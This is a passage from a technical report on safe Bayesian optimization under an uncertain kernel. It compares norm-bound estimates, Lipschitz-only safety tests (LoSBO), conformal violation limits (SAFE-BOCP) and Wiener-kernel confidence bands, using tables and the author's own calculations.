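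- Their restriction responds to data, while a guessed B stays fixed.
- Generous values of N and a cover a broad range of functions. With 500 kernel copies and a = 1, the norm could be as high as 500. In their simulations the algorithm also stayed safe with kernels other than the true one, although no theorem covers that case.

The first point is correct, and the second is an advantage once measurements cover the region that matters. The third is weaker because B depends on typical norms, not the largest possible one. Before any data are collected, a typical norm is about 13. A norm near 500 would require almost all the centres to coincide and almost all the weights to be 1, or almost all to be −1.

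With hundreds of random terms, the random functions are also approximately draws from a GP with a smoother kernel than k (own derivation). A user who accepts them as representative could compute a Bayesian band from that GP without needing B. The guarantee would then hold only on average over plausible functions, as it does with a hyperprior.

### What a large B costs

A user who doubts the estimate can increase B. The cost depends on how the band uses B. In the GP-type band, B multiplies σ directly. Scharnhorst and colleagues instead compute the narrowest band that their assumptions allow. They assume that the noise never exceeds a known limit. At each input x, their method finds the largest and smallest possible f(x) among all functions that

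1. have a norm of at most B, and
2. differ from every measurement by no more than the noise limit.

This search covers infinitely many functions, but Scharnhorst and colleagues prove that it reduces to a convex optimization problem with one variable for each measured input and one for x. Computing the band requires solving two such problems at every x. The paper also gives a wider closed-form band that avoids the optimization.

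The comparison used a function of two variables with 100 measurements. The norm bound estimated from the data was B = 1,200, which was then doubled to 2,400. The table gives the average distance between the upper and lower bounds for both values of B.

| Measurements and noise limit | Optimal band | Closed-form band | GP-type band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 1 | 6.2 → 8.5 | 11.1 → 12.4 | 605 → 1,205 |
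| Grid, 5 | 20.3 → 24.4 | 49.2 → 50.5 | 1,090 → 2,158 |
| Random, 1 | 14.6 → 20.9 | 64.8 → 67.1 | 643 → 1,282 |
| Random, 5 | 40.0 → 52.8 | 312 → 315 | 1,117 → 2,211 |

Doubling B widened the optimal band by 20% to 43% and the GP-type band by almost 100%. With dense data, the measurements and the noise limit already restrict the function strongly, so a larger B allows few additional functions.

The comparison makes the GP-type band look wider than it has to be. It used a unit-variance kernel with B = 1,200 and set λ to the noise variance, although the theorem by Fiedler and colleagues does not require that choice of λ. I roughly estimate that a much smaller λ would reduce the width from 1,090 to about 100 and make it far less sensitive to B.

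Safe exploration also happens at the edge of the data, where the optimal band is more sensitive to B. The table gives the certified radius (own calculation) for the example with one seed and a lengthscale of 0.5, assuming the noise never exceeds 0.26, or 2.6 standard deviations.

| B | Optimal band | GP-type band, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 0.040 |

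The optimal band certifies more at every B, and it certifies the step to x = 0.1 when B is below about 3.7. But doubling B from 1 to 2, or from 2 to 4, at least halves the radius it certifies. Exploration would stop at a norm of 4.4, which is typical of random functions generated for a = 1, but would continue at 1.1, the typical norm for a = 0.1.

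## Taking the kernel out of the safety test

The norm bound B matters for safety because it limits how far a function can fall between a measured input and an untested one. A limit on the function's slope does this directly, without a kernel. Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO) therefore tests safety with a slope limit and a noise limit, and uses the GP only to choose among the inputs that pass. SAFE-BOCP needs neither a norm bound nor a slope limit, but it allows a fixed share of the trials to be unsafe.

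### A safety test with two numbers

Berkenkamp and colleagues removed the Lipschitz constant from SafeOpt's safety test, whereas Fiedler and colleagues keep the constant and remove the GP. Their user supplies a Lipschitz constant L, which the function's slope never exceeds, and a noise limit E, which no measurement error exceeds. After a measurement y at the input xₜ, LoSBO adds to the safe set every x for which

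y − E − L · |x − xₜ| ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. The proof takes three steps:

1. The noise is at most E, so f(xₜ) ≥ y − E.
2. The slope is at most L, so f(x) ≥ f(xₜ) − L · |x − xₜ|.
3. Together these give f(x) ≥ y − E − L · |x − xₜ| ≥ h, so x is safe.

If the seed is safe, every input that LoSBO measures is safe. This guarantee is deterministic and holds for any kernel, lengthscale and β. The user can also re-estimate the hyperparameters during the run, which would be dangerous if LoSBO used the GP to determine which inputs are safe.

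In the example with one seed, y = 1 and h = 0. With E = 0.2 and L = 4, the certified radius is (1 − 0.2)/4 = 0.2, or two grid points on each side, for any lengthscale. With β = 2, the GP's own band gave a radius of 0.23 for a lengthscale of 0.5 and 0.092 for a lengthscale of 0.2.

The rest of the loop follows SafeOpt, except that an input is a possible expander if, for some point outside the safe set, the input's upper bound minus L times the distance to that point is at least the threshold. In the example, the candidate with the widest band is at an edge of the safe set, x = 0.2 or x = −0.2, for both lengthscales. If the algorithm evaluates x = 0.2 and gets 1 again, the safe set extends to x = 0.4.

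A poor GP can still waste measurements, and LoSBO has no guarantee of finding the best reachable input. SafeOpt's convergence proof doesn't apply to LoSBO because it relies on the GP's band to determine the safe set. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some unusual functions properly, although they saw no such case in their experiments.

### A slope limit assumes less than a norm bound

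For the squared-exponential kernel with unit variance, a valid norm bound B and lengthscale ℓ also give a valid slope limit of B/ℓ, because no function of norm B is steeper than that. A valid slope limit does not guarantee a valid B, since the tiny ripple from the previous section adds at most 0.013 to the slope but has a norm of 69.

The slope rule also loses little certified radius in the first step. The table gives this radius around the seed for ℓ = 0.5, with L = B/ℓ and the noise limit of 0.26 from the previous section (own calculation).

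| B | L | Slope rule | Optimal band | GP-type band, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.185 | 0.19 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.040 |

The slope rule certifies a radius at least twice that of the GP-type band, and when B is at least 2 it nearly matches the best possible band. After many measurements a GP can do better because it combines neighbouring values, while the slope rule uses one measurement at a time.

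The rule doesn't use the lengthscale, but a given value of L may be implausible for some lengthscales. If f is a random draw from a GP with lengthscale 0.2, its slope at any given input has a 42% chance of exceeding 4 in absolute value, compared with 5% for lengthscale 0.5 (own calculation). With L = 4, LoSBO certifies x = 0.2 as safe, although a function drawn with lengthscale 0.2 would have about a 23% chance of being unsafe there. Choosing L = 4 rules out those unsafe functions by assumption.

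### LoSBO against Real-β-SafeOpt

Fiedler and colleagues compared LoSBO with Real-β-SafeOpt, their name for SafeOpt with the theoretically valid β. Both algorithms use the same L, but Real-β-SafeOpt starts from the GP's lower bound μ − βσ, while LoSBO starts from y − E. They generated 100 one-dimensional functions of norm 10 for each type of experiment and ran each algorithm 10,000 times per function, with 20 measurements per run. The noise was uniform between −0.01 and 0.01.

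The table gives results for functions from a squared-exponential kernel when the GP uses the correct kernel. Final performance is the function's value at the algorithm's recommended input, measured from the threshold, as a share of the best possible.

| | SafeOpt, β = 2 | Real-β-SafeOpt, correct norm | LoSBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which exploration did not start | 1.93% | 30.40% | 0.018% |
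| Runs with a safety violation | 3.95% | 0 | 0 |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.62% | 0 | 0 |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 82.45% | 90.90% |

Real-β-SafeOpt was safe, but nearly a third of its runs never started, even though it had the exact norm. The cause is the width of the GP's band in the safety test. After one measurement, the band has a half-width of about 1.03 at the measured input, whereas LoSBO subtracts only E = 0.02 (own calculation). The GP's band therefore discards most of the information that a precise measurement gives about that input.

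LoSBO also did better on functions from a Matérn kernel and on squared-exponential functions generated by a different method. The researchers then gave the GP a wrong model in three ways:

- **A lengthscale four times too long.** Both algorithms performed somewhat worse, Real-β-SafeOpt more so, and safety violations appeared. The paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs but in only 943 of 10,000 runs for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, because the average cannot exceed the worst case of 9.43%.
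- **A lengthscale five times too short.** Performance fell further for both.
- **A squared-exponential kernel for Matérn functions, with the right lengthscale.** The results hardly changed. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the lengthscale matters more here than the type of kernel.

LoSBO's safety in these tests follows from its theorem, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L on a fine grid from the true function, which no engineer would know, and added 10%. The difference in performance also comes partly from β, as they acknowledge, since LoSBO explored with an optimistic β = 2 while Real-β-SafeOpt needed a β above 10. They also placed every seed in the same safe region as the function's maximum, so the algorithms never had to find a way around an unsafe region.

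### More than three dimensions

LoSBO needs a grid, which becomes impractical beyond about three dimensions. But its safe set is just a collection of balls around the measured inputs, each with radius (y − E − h)/L. Fiedler and colleagues use this in a variant called LoS-GP-UCB, which keeps the same safety proof but replaces the grid with a standard gradient search. It searches each ball for the highest upper bound μ + βσ and measures at the best point found.

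In one dimension, this variant did slightly worse than LoSBO and better than Real-β-SafeOpt. The researchers also tested it on standard functions in two and six dimensions and a bell-shaped function in ten, using 100 runs of 100 measurements each. A follow-up paper, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, calls the performance excellent. But these higher-dimensional tests compared the variant only with random search, so they don't show how it performs against other safe algorithms in high dimensions.

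### Where L could come from

Tokmak and colleagues, who estimate the norm bound from data, object that L and E are also unknown, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating a norm. They are right about estimates from measurements, because if the measurements miss a spike, the estimate of the steepest slope can be too low, just as the estimate of the norm can.

But an engineer may know L from another source. The control paper suggests physical knowledge or accurate simulations, and says that practitioners have to judge the assumptions case by case. They can at least judge a slope, because unlike an RKHS norm it has a meaning in their own units, such as centimetres of tracking error per unit of controller gain.

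L also only has to limit the slope where the function is at or above the threshold, which is a weaker requirement than the theorem suggests (own derivation). Along a straight line from a safe measured input, the function cannot fall to the threshold sooner than a slope of L allows, and its behavior below the threshold does not affect the test. An engineer can therefore ignore steep slopes deep in the unsafe region when choosing L, although they would count toward the RKHS norm.

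Steep drops that begin in the safe region, such as those at the edge of a controller's stability, remain a problem. Any valid L is then very large, and if the performance score jumps, no finite L is valid. The slope assumption suits systems whose performance declines gradually and noticeably before they fail.

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues applied the method to a self-driving car in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025). The algorithm tuned the controller that steers the car along a planned path, trying each setting for one lap of a test track. Their version, MCLoSBO, handles several safety functions, each with its own L and E, and a new setting has to pass the test for all of them. They suggest obtaining each L from a sensitivity analysis or simulation data. In simulation, MCLoSBO performed about as well as a version of SafeOpt that handles several constraints.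 On the real car, it improved the initial controller without leaving the track or violating any other constraint.

That is good evidence that engineers can use the method, but weaker evidence that their values of L were valid. A cautious search can succeed with a wrong L if the function changes slowly in the region searched. An L from simulation also depends on the simulator's accuracy near the safety limits.

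### If L is wrong

If L is too small, LoSBO can certify unsafe inputs. Suppose the true limit in the example is 6 instead of 4. The function may then be as low as 0.8 − 6 × 0.2 = −0.4 at x = 0.2, an input that LoSBO has certified. If two measurements differ by more than 2E plus L times the distance between their inputs, then L or E is too small. But finding such a pair may require measuring at an unsafe input, and even if no pair fails this test, the slope may exceed the limit beyond the measured inputs.

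If L is too large, the test is again over-conservative. With y = 1 and E = 0.2, the certified radius falls below the grid step of 0.1 once L exceeds 8, and the safe set stops growing. Without a grid, exploration continues in smaller steps. If every measurement is 1, moving a distance of 1 from the seed takes 5 steps with L = 4 and 50 steps with L = 40 (own calculation). A single steep place in the safe region requires a large L, which slows the search everywhere.

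The search also stalls near the threshold. With L = 4 and a grid step of 0.1, a measurement must be at least 0.6 to certify a neighbouring point. A GP with a suitable lengthscale could predict that the function is levelling off, allowing the search to continue, but the slope rule always allows for the steepest possible fall.

### If the noise has no limit

Sensors with a fixed range have a natural E, but many noise models, including the Gaussian, are unbounded. The proof fails only if a measurement is too high by more than E. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and E = 0.2, this has a 2.3% chance of happening in each measurement and a 50% chance of happening at least once in 30 (own calculation). Such an error leads to an unsafe trial only if the function also falls steeply nearby.

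Repeating a measurement raises the chance of failure. LoSBO keeps every input that any measurement has ever certified, so the highest reading at each point decides the result, whereas a GP would average the readings. Raising E to 0.34 reduces the chance of failure over 30 measurements to 1% and shrinks the certified radius from 0.2 to 0.165. For Gaussian noise, the loss of radius is modest, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

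Fiedler and colleagues point out that the limit may vary with the input and over time, and may differ for errors in the two directions. They also suggest setting E to twice the true noise limit in some cases, as they did in their experiments. This prevents false alarms, in which a safe input close to the threshold produces a reading below it that looks like a violation and may trigger an emergency stop.

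*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) later proposed a way to set the noise limit when the noise has heavier tails. At each step, the method draws many random samples from the noise distribution and takes the largest absolute value as the limit. The number of samples grows slowly with the step number so that the limits are reliable throughout the run. This requires a source of noise samples, such as a model of the sensor. The paper's algorithm combines the noise limit with a known RKHS norm, so it needs the assumption that LoSBO removes.

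LoSBO could use the same noise limit, since its proof allows E to change from step to step. Keeping the chance that any of 30 measurements exceeds its limit to 1%, with 99% confidence in the sampling, would take about 36,000 samples at the last step (own calculation). For Gaussian noise, the largest of these is typically 4.3 standard deviations. For a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with two degrees of freedom), it is about 200 times the scale of the noise, which is so large that LoSBO would certify nothing in the example.

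### Adjusting the multiplier after each violation

Even when no valid L is known, an algorithm can control how often its trials are unsafe. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) presents SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that lets the user choose a number of trials T and the share α of them that may be unsafe. It adjusts the multiplier β in SafeOpt using online conformal prediction, a family of methods that widen or narrow a model's uncertainty intervals according to its recent errors.

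In the simpler version, measurements of safety are noiseless, so the algorithm always knows whether a trial was unsafe. It keeps a running score e, which it updates after each trial:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + η (vₜ − a).

Here vₜ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η > 0 sets the size of the adjustments, and a is an internal target slightly stricter than α:

a = (Tα − 1 − (1 − e₁)/η) / (T − 1).

The score e determines the multiplier β. For e between 0 and 1, β is the value at which a GP band would contain the function at a single input with probability e if the model were right. For example, e = 0.954 gives β = 2. If e ≤ 0, β is 0. If e ≥ 1, β is infinite and the algorithm can measure only the seed.

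The theorem guarantees that at most αT of the T trials are unsafe, whatever the safety function. The proof uses the rule that the next trial is at the seed once e reaches 1. The seed is safe, so e then falls. A violation can therefore happen only while e is below 1, so e never rises above 1 + η(1 − a). Since e grows with the number of violations so far, minus an allowance of a per trial, this bound on e also bounds the number of violations, and the formula for a makes that second bound exactly αT.

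No step of the proof uses the kernel, so the theorem would hold even if the GP's predictions were random guesses. It requires a ≥ 0, which the paper does not state (own derivation). This condition means αT must be at least 1 + (1 − e₁)/η, which is always more than 1. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee a run without violations, although the paper claims the theorem holds for every α > 0. With T = 50 and α = 0.01, a single unsafe trial breaks the limit, and the algorithm may run one before it has any feedback.

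### The algorithm spends its allowance

The rule lowers β after every safe trial, even if the band was right. With T = 50, α = 0.1, η = 2 and a starting multiplier of β = 2, β falls to 1.26 after one safe trial and to 0 after six (own calculation). When β = 0, the algorithm certifies every input whose predicted value is above the threshold. In the example with one seed, the prediction is positive everywhere, so the whole domain would count as safe.

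A violation at that point makes β infinite, and the next six trials all take place at the seed. Then β returns to about 1.4 and begins to fall again, so the algorithm alternates between caution and risk. Unlike the other methods, it cannot stay stuck at the seed, because repeated safe measurements there eventually reduce β enough to let it leave, even though its data don't justify the risk.

Noisy measurements don't show for certain which trials were unsafe, so the second version of SAFE-BOCP counts every reading below a raised threshold as a violation. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, T = 25 and a permitted failure probability δ = 0.1, the raised threshold is 0.26 above the real one (own calculation). With probability at least 1 − δ, the count includes every unsafe trial, in which case the share of unsafe trials is at most α.

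The published proof assumes that trials at the seed never count as violations, but a noisy reading of a safe seed can fall below the raised threshold. The theorem still holds, because such false alarms only make the algorithm more conservative (own derivation). If the seed's true value is below the raised threshold, though, they may keep the algorithm at the seed for the rest of the run.

This version also requires knowing how often large noise values occur. Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate this from noise samples, but using the estimate slightly lowers the guarantee. For the settings above, keeping that reduction to at most 5% would take about 85,000 samples (own calculation).

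### Results with a wrong lengthscale

Zhang and colleagues first used a synthetic safety function with a lengthscale of 0.9 and gave the GP either the correct lengthscale or a lengthscale of 2.7. They averaged the noiseless results over 1,000 runs.

With the correct lengthscale, 20 trials and a sufficient norm bound, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best possible value. SAFE-BOCP, which was allowed two unsafe trials, reached 84.5%, so allowing violations helped very little when the model was right. With the wrong lengthscale, SafeOpt's violation rate exceeded even the 10% allowed for SAFE-BOCP, while SAFE-BOCP stayed below that limit and reached about 87.5% of the best possible value. In a longer test with α = 0.3, SAFE-BOCP reached 97.5% after 20 trials, compared with 94.5% for SafeOpt after 25.

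In the noisy tests, the second version met its target at every noise level. With the wrong lengthscale, SafeOpt met the same target only when the noise was large, because its β grows with the noise. The results were similar in a simulated chemical reactor, where the algorithms chose the temperature and acidity.

In the remaining test, the algorithms recommended 100 films to each of 10 users, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all unsafe recommendations, made some when run with a guessed norm bound of 3. SAFE-BOCP, which allows a chosen share of them, stayed below each chosen limit. These results match the theorem, but they compare algorithms with different goals.

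### When a limit on the rate is enough

A limit on the violation rate covers only the total number of unsafe trials, so unlike a guarantee of no violations, it gives no assurance about the next trial. With T = 50 and α = 0.1, five trials may be unsafe, including the first. The limit also counts all violations equally, whether the result is a reading just below the threshold or a destroyed machine. The proof assumes that the system can return to the seed after a violation, which a crashed drone cannot do.

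The weaker guarantee is enough when each failure does little harm and is reversible, and only the number of failures matters. Examples include a bad film recommendation and a spoiled laboratory batch. A robot's fall may also qualify if it only ends the trial. Fiedler and colleagues note that a few crashes are then acceptable, because tolerating them allows bolder exploration and can lead to a better final controller.

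Zhang and colleagues also mention drug discovery, where a company tests molecules on patients and wants few of the molecules to cause side effects. A limit on the rate may be reasonable when the side effects are mild, but when they are serious it would permit harm to a fixed share of the test groups. The company would then need a test that rules out each dangerous trial in advance.

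## Coverage against growth of the safe set: what the seven cases show

SAFE-BOCP can always keep exploring because it doesn't guarantee that each trial is safe. The other methods with a safety guarantee do, either exactly or with high probability, and most of them need a wider band as a result. Researchers have rarely tested a band at its full proven width. One study did so for SafeOpt with a known kernel, and nearly a third of its runs never started. Methods can avoid some of this loss of exploration, but not all of it.

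### The methods side by side

| Case | What the guarantee covers | What the user supplies | Type of guarantee | What widens the band | Width in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter lengthscale | Functions of bounded norm at any lengthscale above a lower limit | Lower limit and B | For each function | Larger σ and larger B | Proven formula, without the necessary increase in B |
| Distance between kernels | Every kernel within ε̃ of the assumed one | ε̃, and B under the true kernel | For each function | ε̃ and the size of the data | Full proven width |
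| Hyperprior | Lengthscales in a box with most of the posterior probability | Hyperprior | Average over functions and lengthscales | Size of the box and of the data | Smaller |
| Task correlations | A plausible set of correlations | Hyperprior and a shared lengthscale | Average over functions and correlations | Range of correlations and size of the data | Smaller |
| Candidate list | Every kernel on the list | A list that contains the true kernel | For each kernel | The most pessimistic candidate | Constant β = 3 in the CVaR tests |
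| Estimated norm | Functions that resemble the random ones | Kernel and settings for the random functions | Average over such functions | More or larger random terms | Smaller, if the code follows the printed formulas |
| Slope limit (LoSBO) | Every function with slope at most L | L and a noise limit E | Certain, for each function | L and E | Proven test, with L taken from the true function |
| Violation limit (SAFE-BOCP) | Every safety function | Permitted share of unsafe trials | Limit on that share | Recent violations | Proven rule |

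Adaptive GP-UCB is missing from the first row because it guarantees low regret and no safety.

Only the kernel-distance experiment used the full band width that its theorem requires for a GP with an uncertain kernel. The half-width was 95, for functions that never exceed 2. The hyperprior and correlation experiments left out the terms that make their theorems conservative. So none of these experiments shows a GP band that is both proven for an uncertain kernel and narrow enough for the safe set to grow. LoSBO had a proof and its safe set grew, but only with a slope limit that no engineer would know.

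The published bands for kernel distance, hyperpriors and correlations have a minimum width, however much data the user collects. With the shorter-lengthscale band or a candidate list, repeating the measurement at the seed shrinks the band there towards zero width. In these two cases, if the seed is strictly above the threshold, a small enough step away from it eventually becomes safe to take.

### How often a valid bound stops exploration

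Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with the theoretical β on their 100 functions of norm 10, setting the norm bound to the correct value, a quarter of that value, and twice that value. The first row of the table is this report's own calculation, and the other rows are their results.

| | β = 2 | B = 2.5 | B = 10 (correct) | B = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width at the seed after one measurement | 0.20 | 0.29 | 1.03 | 2.03 |
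| Runs that did not start | 1.93% | 3.16% | 30.40% | 68.34% |
| Runs with a violation | 3.95% | 0.86% | 0 | 0 |
| The same, for the worst function | 28.62% | 13.38% | 0 | 0 |
| Final performance | 88.75% | 88.76% | 82.45% | 76.69% |

The paper does not define "not started", but the term presumably means the safe set never grew beyond the initial inputs. Doubling a correct norm bound more than doubled the share of such runs. In practice, a guess of B to within a factor of two would be a good one, so the last column may be more realistic than the one before it.

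With B = 2.5 the bound is invalid, yet violations occurred in only 0.86% of runs, below the permitted 1%. Someone who looked only at the average over many functions would have accepted the bound, even though the violation rate for the worst function was 13 times the permitted rate. The test function quoted in the first section has the same violation rate for β = 2 as the worst of the 100, so it is an example of how bad the heuristic can be rather than of its typical behavior.

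Final performance understates how much is lost when a run stops, because the seeds came from the same safe region as the maximum and a run that never left its seed still scored well. If the runs that did leave their seeds ended at the same level for B = 10 and B = 20, a run that never left scored about 72% (own calculation). An engineer who starts from a poor controller would lose more.

Part of the 30% also comes from the GP's noise variance λ. According to the paper, λ was set to 0.01, although the noise itself never exceeded 0.01, so its variance was at most 0.0001. The theorem holds for any λ. With λ = 0.0001 and the correct norm, the half-width at the seed would be 0.14 instead of 1.03, which is narrower than the heuristic band in the table (own calculation). The band would be wider far from the data, but this version of SafeOpt uses a slope limit to extend the safe set from inputs it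 has already certified, so the width at the seed determines whether a run starts.

The heuristic SafeOpt failed to start about 100 times as often as LoSBO, which fits this explanation. With λ = 0.0001, both would subtract about 0.02 at the seed and should start about equally often.

A growing safe set is no evidence that the band is valid, because a lengthscale that is too long also narrows the band, as in the misspecified runs of the same study.

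Fiedler and colleagues argue that comparing the performance of heuristic and rigorous versions is not meaningful, because a user who finds a good β by trial and error has already run the unsafe trials that the algorithm was supposed to prevent. They conclude that SafeOpt as people use it is "cautious" and does not enforce a hard safety constraint. This fits the table, where β = 2 is safe for most functions but fails badly for a few.

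### Why smooth data cannot narrow a valid band

In 1997, Mark Low proved a limit on confidence intervals for a function's value at one point. If an interval has the right coverage for a whole class of functions, its average length for the smooth members of the class cannot be much shorter than the rough members require. This is the classical objection to hoping for a band that starts wide and narrows once the measurements look smooth.

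The following derivation of the RKHS version is my own. It uses the shortest lengthscale that the band has to cover and a norm bound B under that lengthscale, and it assumes that the user fixed the measured inputs in advance.

1. Let m be the smallest norm of any function that agrees with the true one at the measured inputs, and σ₀(z) the posterior standard deviation at an unmeasured input z when λ = 0.
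2. Among the functions of norm at most B that agree with the true one at the measured inputs, the values at z extend √(B² − m²) · σ₀(z) to either side of the smallest-norm function.
3. All these functions produce measurements with the same distribution, so no method can tell them apart.
4. A band with coverage 1 − δ for each of them contains both extremes with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Its half-width at z is then at least √(B² − m²) · σ₀(z).

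The measured values affect this limit only through m. Data that look smooth have a small m. For a given B, a smaller m leaves more of the norm bound for a hidden dip, so the required band is wider.

In the example with one seed, suppose the shortest lengthscale is 0.2 and the user knows that f(0) = 1. If the norm bound B exceeds 2.13, some permitted function is negative at x = 0.1, so no valid method can certify that input by measuring the seed (own calculation). The standard frequentist band does not certify x = 0.1 even at B = 1. A better proof may therefore help when B is between 1 and 2.13, but only a new assumption or a new seed can help when B is larger.

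Liu and Singh (2023), in *Adaptation to Misspecified Kernel Regularity in Kernelised Bandits*, prove a related limit for regret. They study kernels of unknown regularity, which is the rate at which the kernel's Fourier transform decays and which determines how many derivatives the functions have. For Matérn kernels it corresponds to the smoothness parameter ν. An algorithm that knows ν can keep its total regret after T measurements in one dimension to about T^((ν+1)/(2ν+1)), ignoring logarithms. No algorithm can achieve the best rate for two different values of ν at once. If it has the best rate for ν̃, its regret on some function with a smaller ν is at least of order

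T^((1 + 2ν̃ + ν̃ν) / ((1 + 2ν̃)(1 + ν))).

For ν̃ = 2.5 and ν = 1.5, the exponent is 0.65, compared with 0.625 for an algorithm that knows the true ν. After 10,000 measurements, the difference amounts to a factor of about 1.26, ignoring constants (own calculation). An existing method, CORRAL, comes close to the limit by running several optimization algorithms, each with its own assumption about smoothness, and shifting measurements towards those that do well.

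So in optimization, not knowing the smoothness increases regret by a moderate amount. Liu and Singh add that the best achievable rate need not get worse if only the final recommendation counts. As with Adaptive GP-UCB, neither statement carries over to safety, because their theorem is about regret and, unlike Low's result, does not limit the width of a band.

Adaptive bands become possible under extra conditions. Statisticians often assume self-similarity, which means that a function that is rough at fine scales is also rough at scales coarse enough for the data to reveal. Smooth data are then evidence of a smooth function. A safety function that drops sharply at the edge of stability may well violate this assumption. Shape conditions such as concavity can also help. If the safety function is known to be concave, every input between two safe inputs is safe, whatever the kernel, but concavity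 alone cannot certify inputs beyond the outermost seeds.

### A tighter band from the same assumptions

The standard frequentist band multiplies its whole noise term by σ(x). Far from the data σ(x) is large because measurements are missing, and noise has little to do with it. Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser (2024), in *Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression*, separate the two sources of error. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights h, so Gaussian noise of standard deviation R contributes an error with standard deviation s(x) = R‖h‖. With λ = R², their band is

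|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B √(σ²(x) − s²(x)) + √(2 ln(2/δ)) · s(x).

The first term bounds the error that would remain without noise, and the second bounds the weighted noise. The multiplier of the second term stays constant, while the noise multiplier in the standard band grows with the amount of data. Molodchyk and colleagues prove that their band is narrower than the standard one when the determinant of I + K/λ exceeds 4. With at least two measurements, it is also narrower than the band from Proposition 2 in the section on kernel distance, which holds for inputs fixed in advance.

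The improvement can determine whether exploration continues. The table uses the one-seed example with δ = 0.01, lengthscale 0.2 and B = 1.58. These values make the band valid for every function of norm at most 1 under some lengthscale between 0.2 and 0.5. All measured values average 1 (own calculation).

| Measurements | Lower bound at x = 0.1, standard band | Lower bound at x = 0.1, Wiener band |
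|---|---|---|
| One at the seed | −1.66 | −0.15 |
| Five at the seed | −1.72 | 0.01 |
| One each at x = 0 and at a second seed, x = 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.50 |

Repeating the measurement at the seed widens the standard band at x = 0.1, because β grows faster than σ(0.1) falls. With the Wiener band, five measurements at the seed are enough to certify x = 0.1. If B exceeds 1.88, no number of measurements at the seed would be enough.

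The comparison is somewhat unfair to the standard band, which holds at all inputs and for measurements that the algorithm chooses as it runs. The Wiener theorem covers one input at a time, and its proof requires inputs chosen in advance. Neither limitation matters when all measurements are at the seed, because a single average noise value affects the predictions at all inputs. For the second seed, the table already uses a larger multiplier that covers 21 grid points.

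The paper claims that each input its algorithm selects is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, but the bound behind this claim holds separately for each fixed input. This is a problem at later steps, where the algorithm uses earlier data to select inputs that look safe. Noise is more likely to have pushed the prediction up at these inputs. Molodchyk and colleagues leave extending the bound to inputs chosen this way for future work.

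Measuring in batches is one way to keep the guarantee (own derivation). The algorithm chooses all inputs of a batch before seeing any of its results, then applies the Wiener band to that batch alone. Given the earlier data, the batch's inputs are fixed and its noise is new, so the proof applies. If the user divides δ = 0.01 among ten batches, each step of 0.1 in the example takes seven measurements instead of five. The drawback is that each band ignores the data from other batches. Liu and Singh note that SupKernelUCB, an optimization algorithm that relies on batching, has good theoretical regret but performs poorly in practice.

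Molodchyk and colleagues tested their band on a cubic function of one variable, with noise of standard deviation 1 and a single safe starting input. Over 100 runs of 100 steps each, the safe set reached its final size after about 20 steps with their band, but grew more slowly and stayed smaller with the other two. Compared with their band, total regret was 117% higher with the standard band and 210% higher with Proposition 2. The noise multiplier in Proposition 2 rises to 12.9 by the last step, while the Wiener multiplier stays at 3.9 (own calculation from the formulas). The norm bound, B = 3, came from the true function, so the results show how much a better treatment of noise can gain when B is known. A user who overestimates B would lose much of that gain.

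### Smaller steps and more seeds

A finer grid needs no new assumption, and the user may need it only at the start. In the one-seed example with lengthscale 0.2 and β = 2, an algorithm that measures a value of 1 at x = 0.09 certifies everything up to 0.20 as safe (own calculation). Two nearby measurements show that the function is not falling steeply, so the original step of 0.1 is then small enough. A few extra grid points around the seed would therefore have kept exploration going with only one extra measurement.

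If the lower bound at the seed is below the threshold, no choice of grid helps. This stopped many of the runs with B = 10, where the band reached 1.03 below the prediction at the seed. The minimum widths of the published kernel-distance, hyperprior and correlation bands cause the same failure. The user then has to repeat the measurement, reduce the noise or use a different band.

Smaller steps also require more computation, because halving the step in d dimensions multiplies the number of grid points by 2^d. Local grids and searches without a grid reduce this computation, but not the number of trials needed to cross a wide safe region in small steps.

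Additional seeds are more powerful because they provide information that the algorithm could not safely collect. With β = 2 and measured values of 1, a single seed certifies inputs up to 0.46 lengthscales away. Two seeds certify the input halfway between them if they are at most 1.9 lengthscales apart (own calculation). Seeds much further apart each have their own small safe set, while seeds that almost coincide act mostly as a repeated measurement.

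The user has to know that the extra seeds are safe. Logs from normal operation are a good source if the system has not changed since. Simulated results are suitable only if the user also accounts for the simulator's error. A seed further above the threshold also helps the Wiener band. In the first row of the table above, a seed value of 1.18 instead of 1 would have been enough to certify x = 0.1 after one measurement. But a higher seed value can require a larger B.

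### Collecting data when no action is certified

The remedies so far require waiting for a certified input. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that cannot wait, such as a moving car. The car's state changes continuously, so the controller has to choose an action at every moment, even when it cannot certify any.

Their method uses a control barrier function, a known function of the state that is non-negative exactly in the safe states. As the state approaches the boundary, some action must always be able to keep this function from falling too fast. The unknown part is how actions change the state, and a GP learns it:

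1. The controller computes a lower bound on the barrier function's rate of change for each action.
2. If at least one action passes the safety condition, the controller applies the one closest to what the ordinary controller would do.
3. If none passes, it applies the action with the highest upper bound for a short time Δt, measures how the state changes, updates the GP and tries again.

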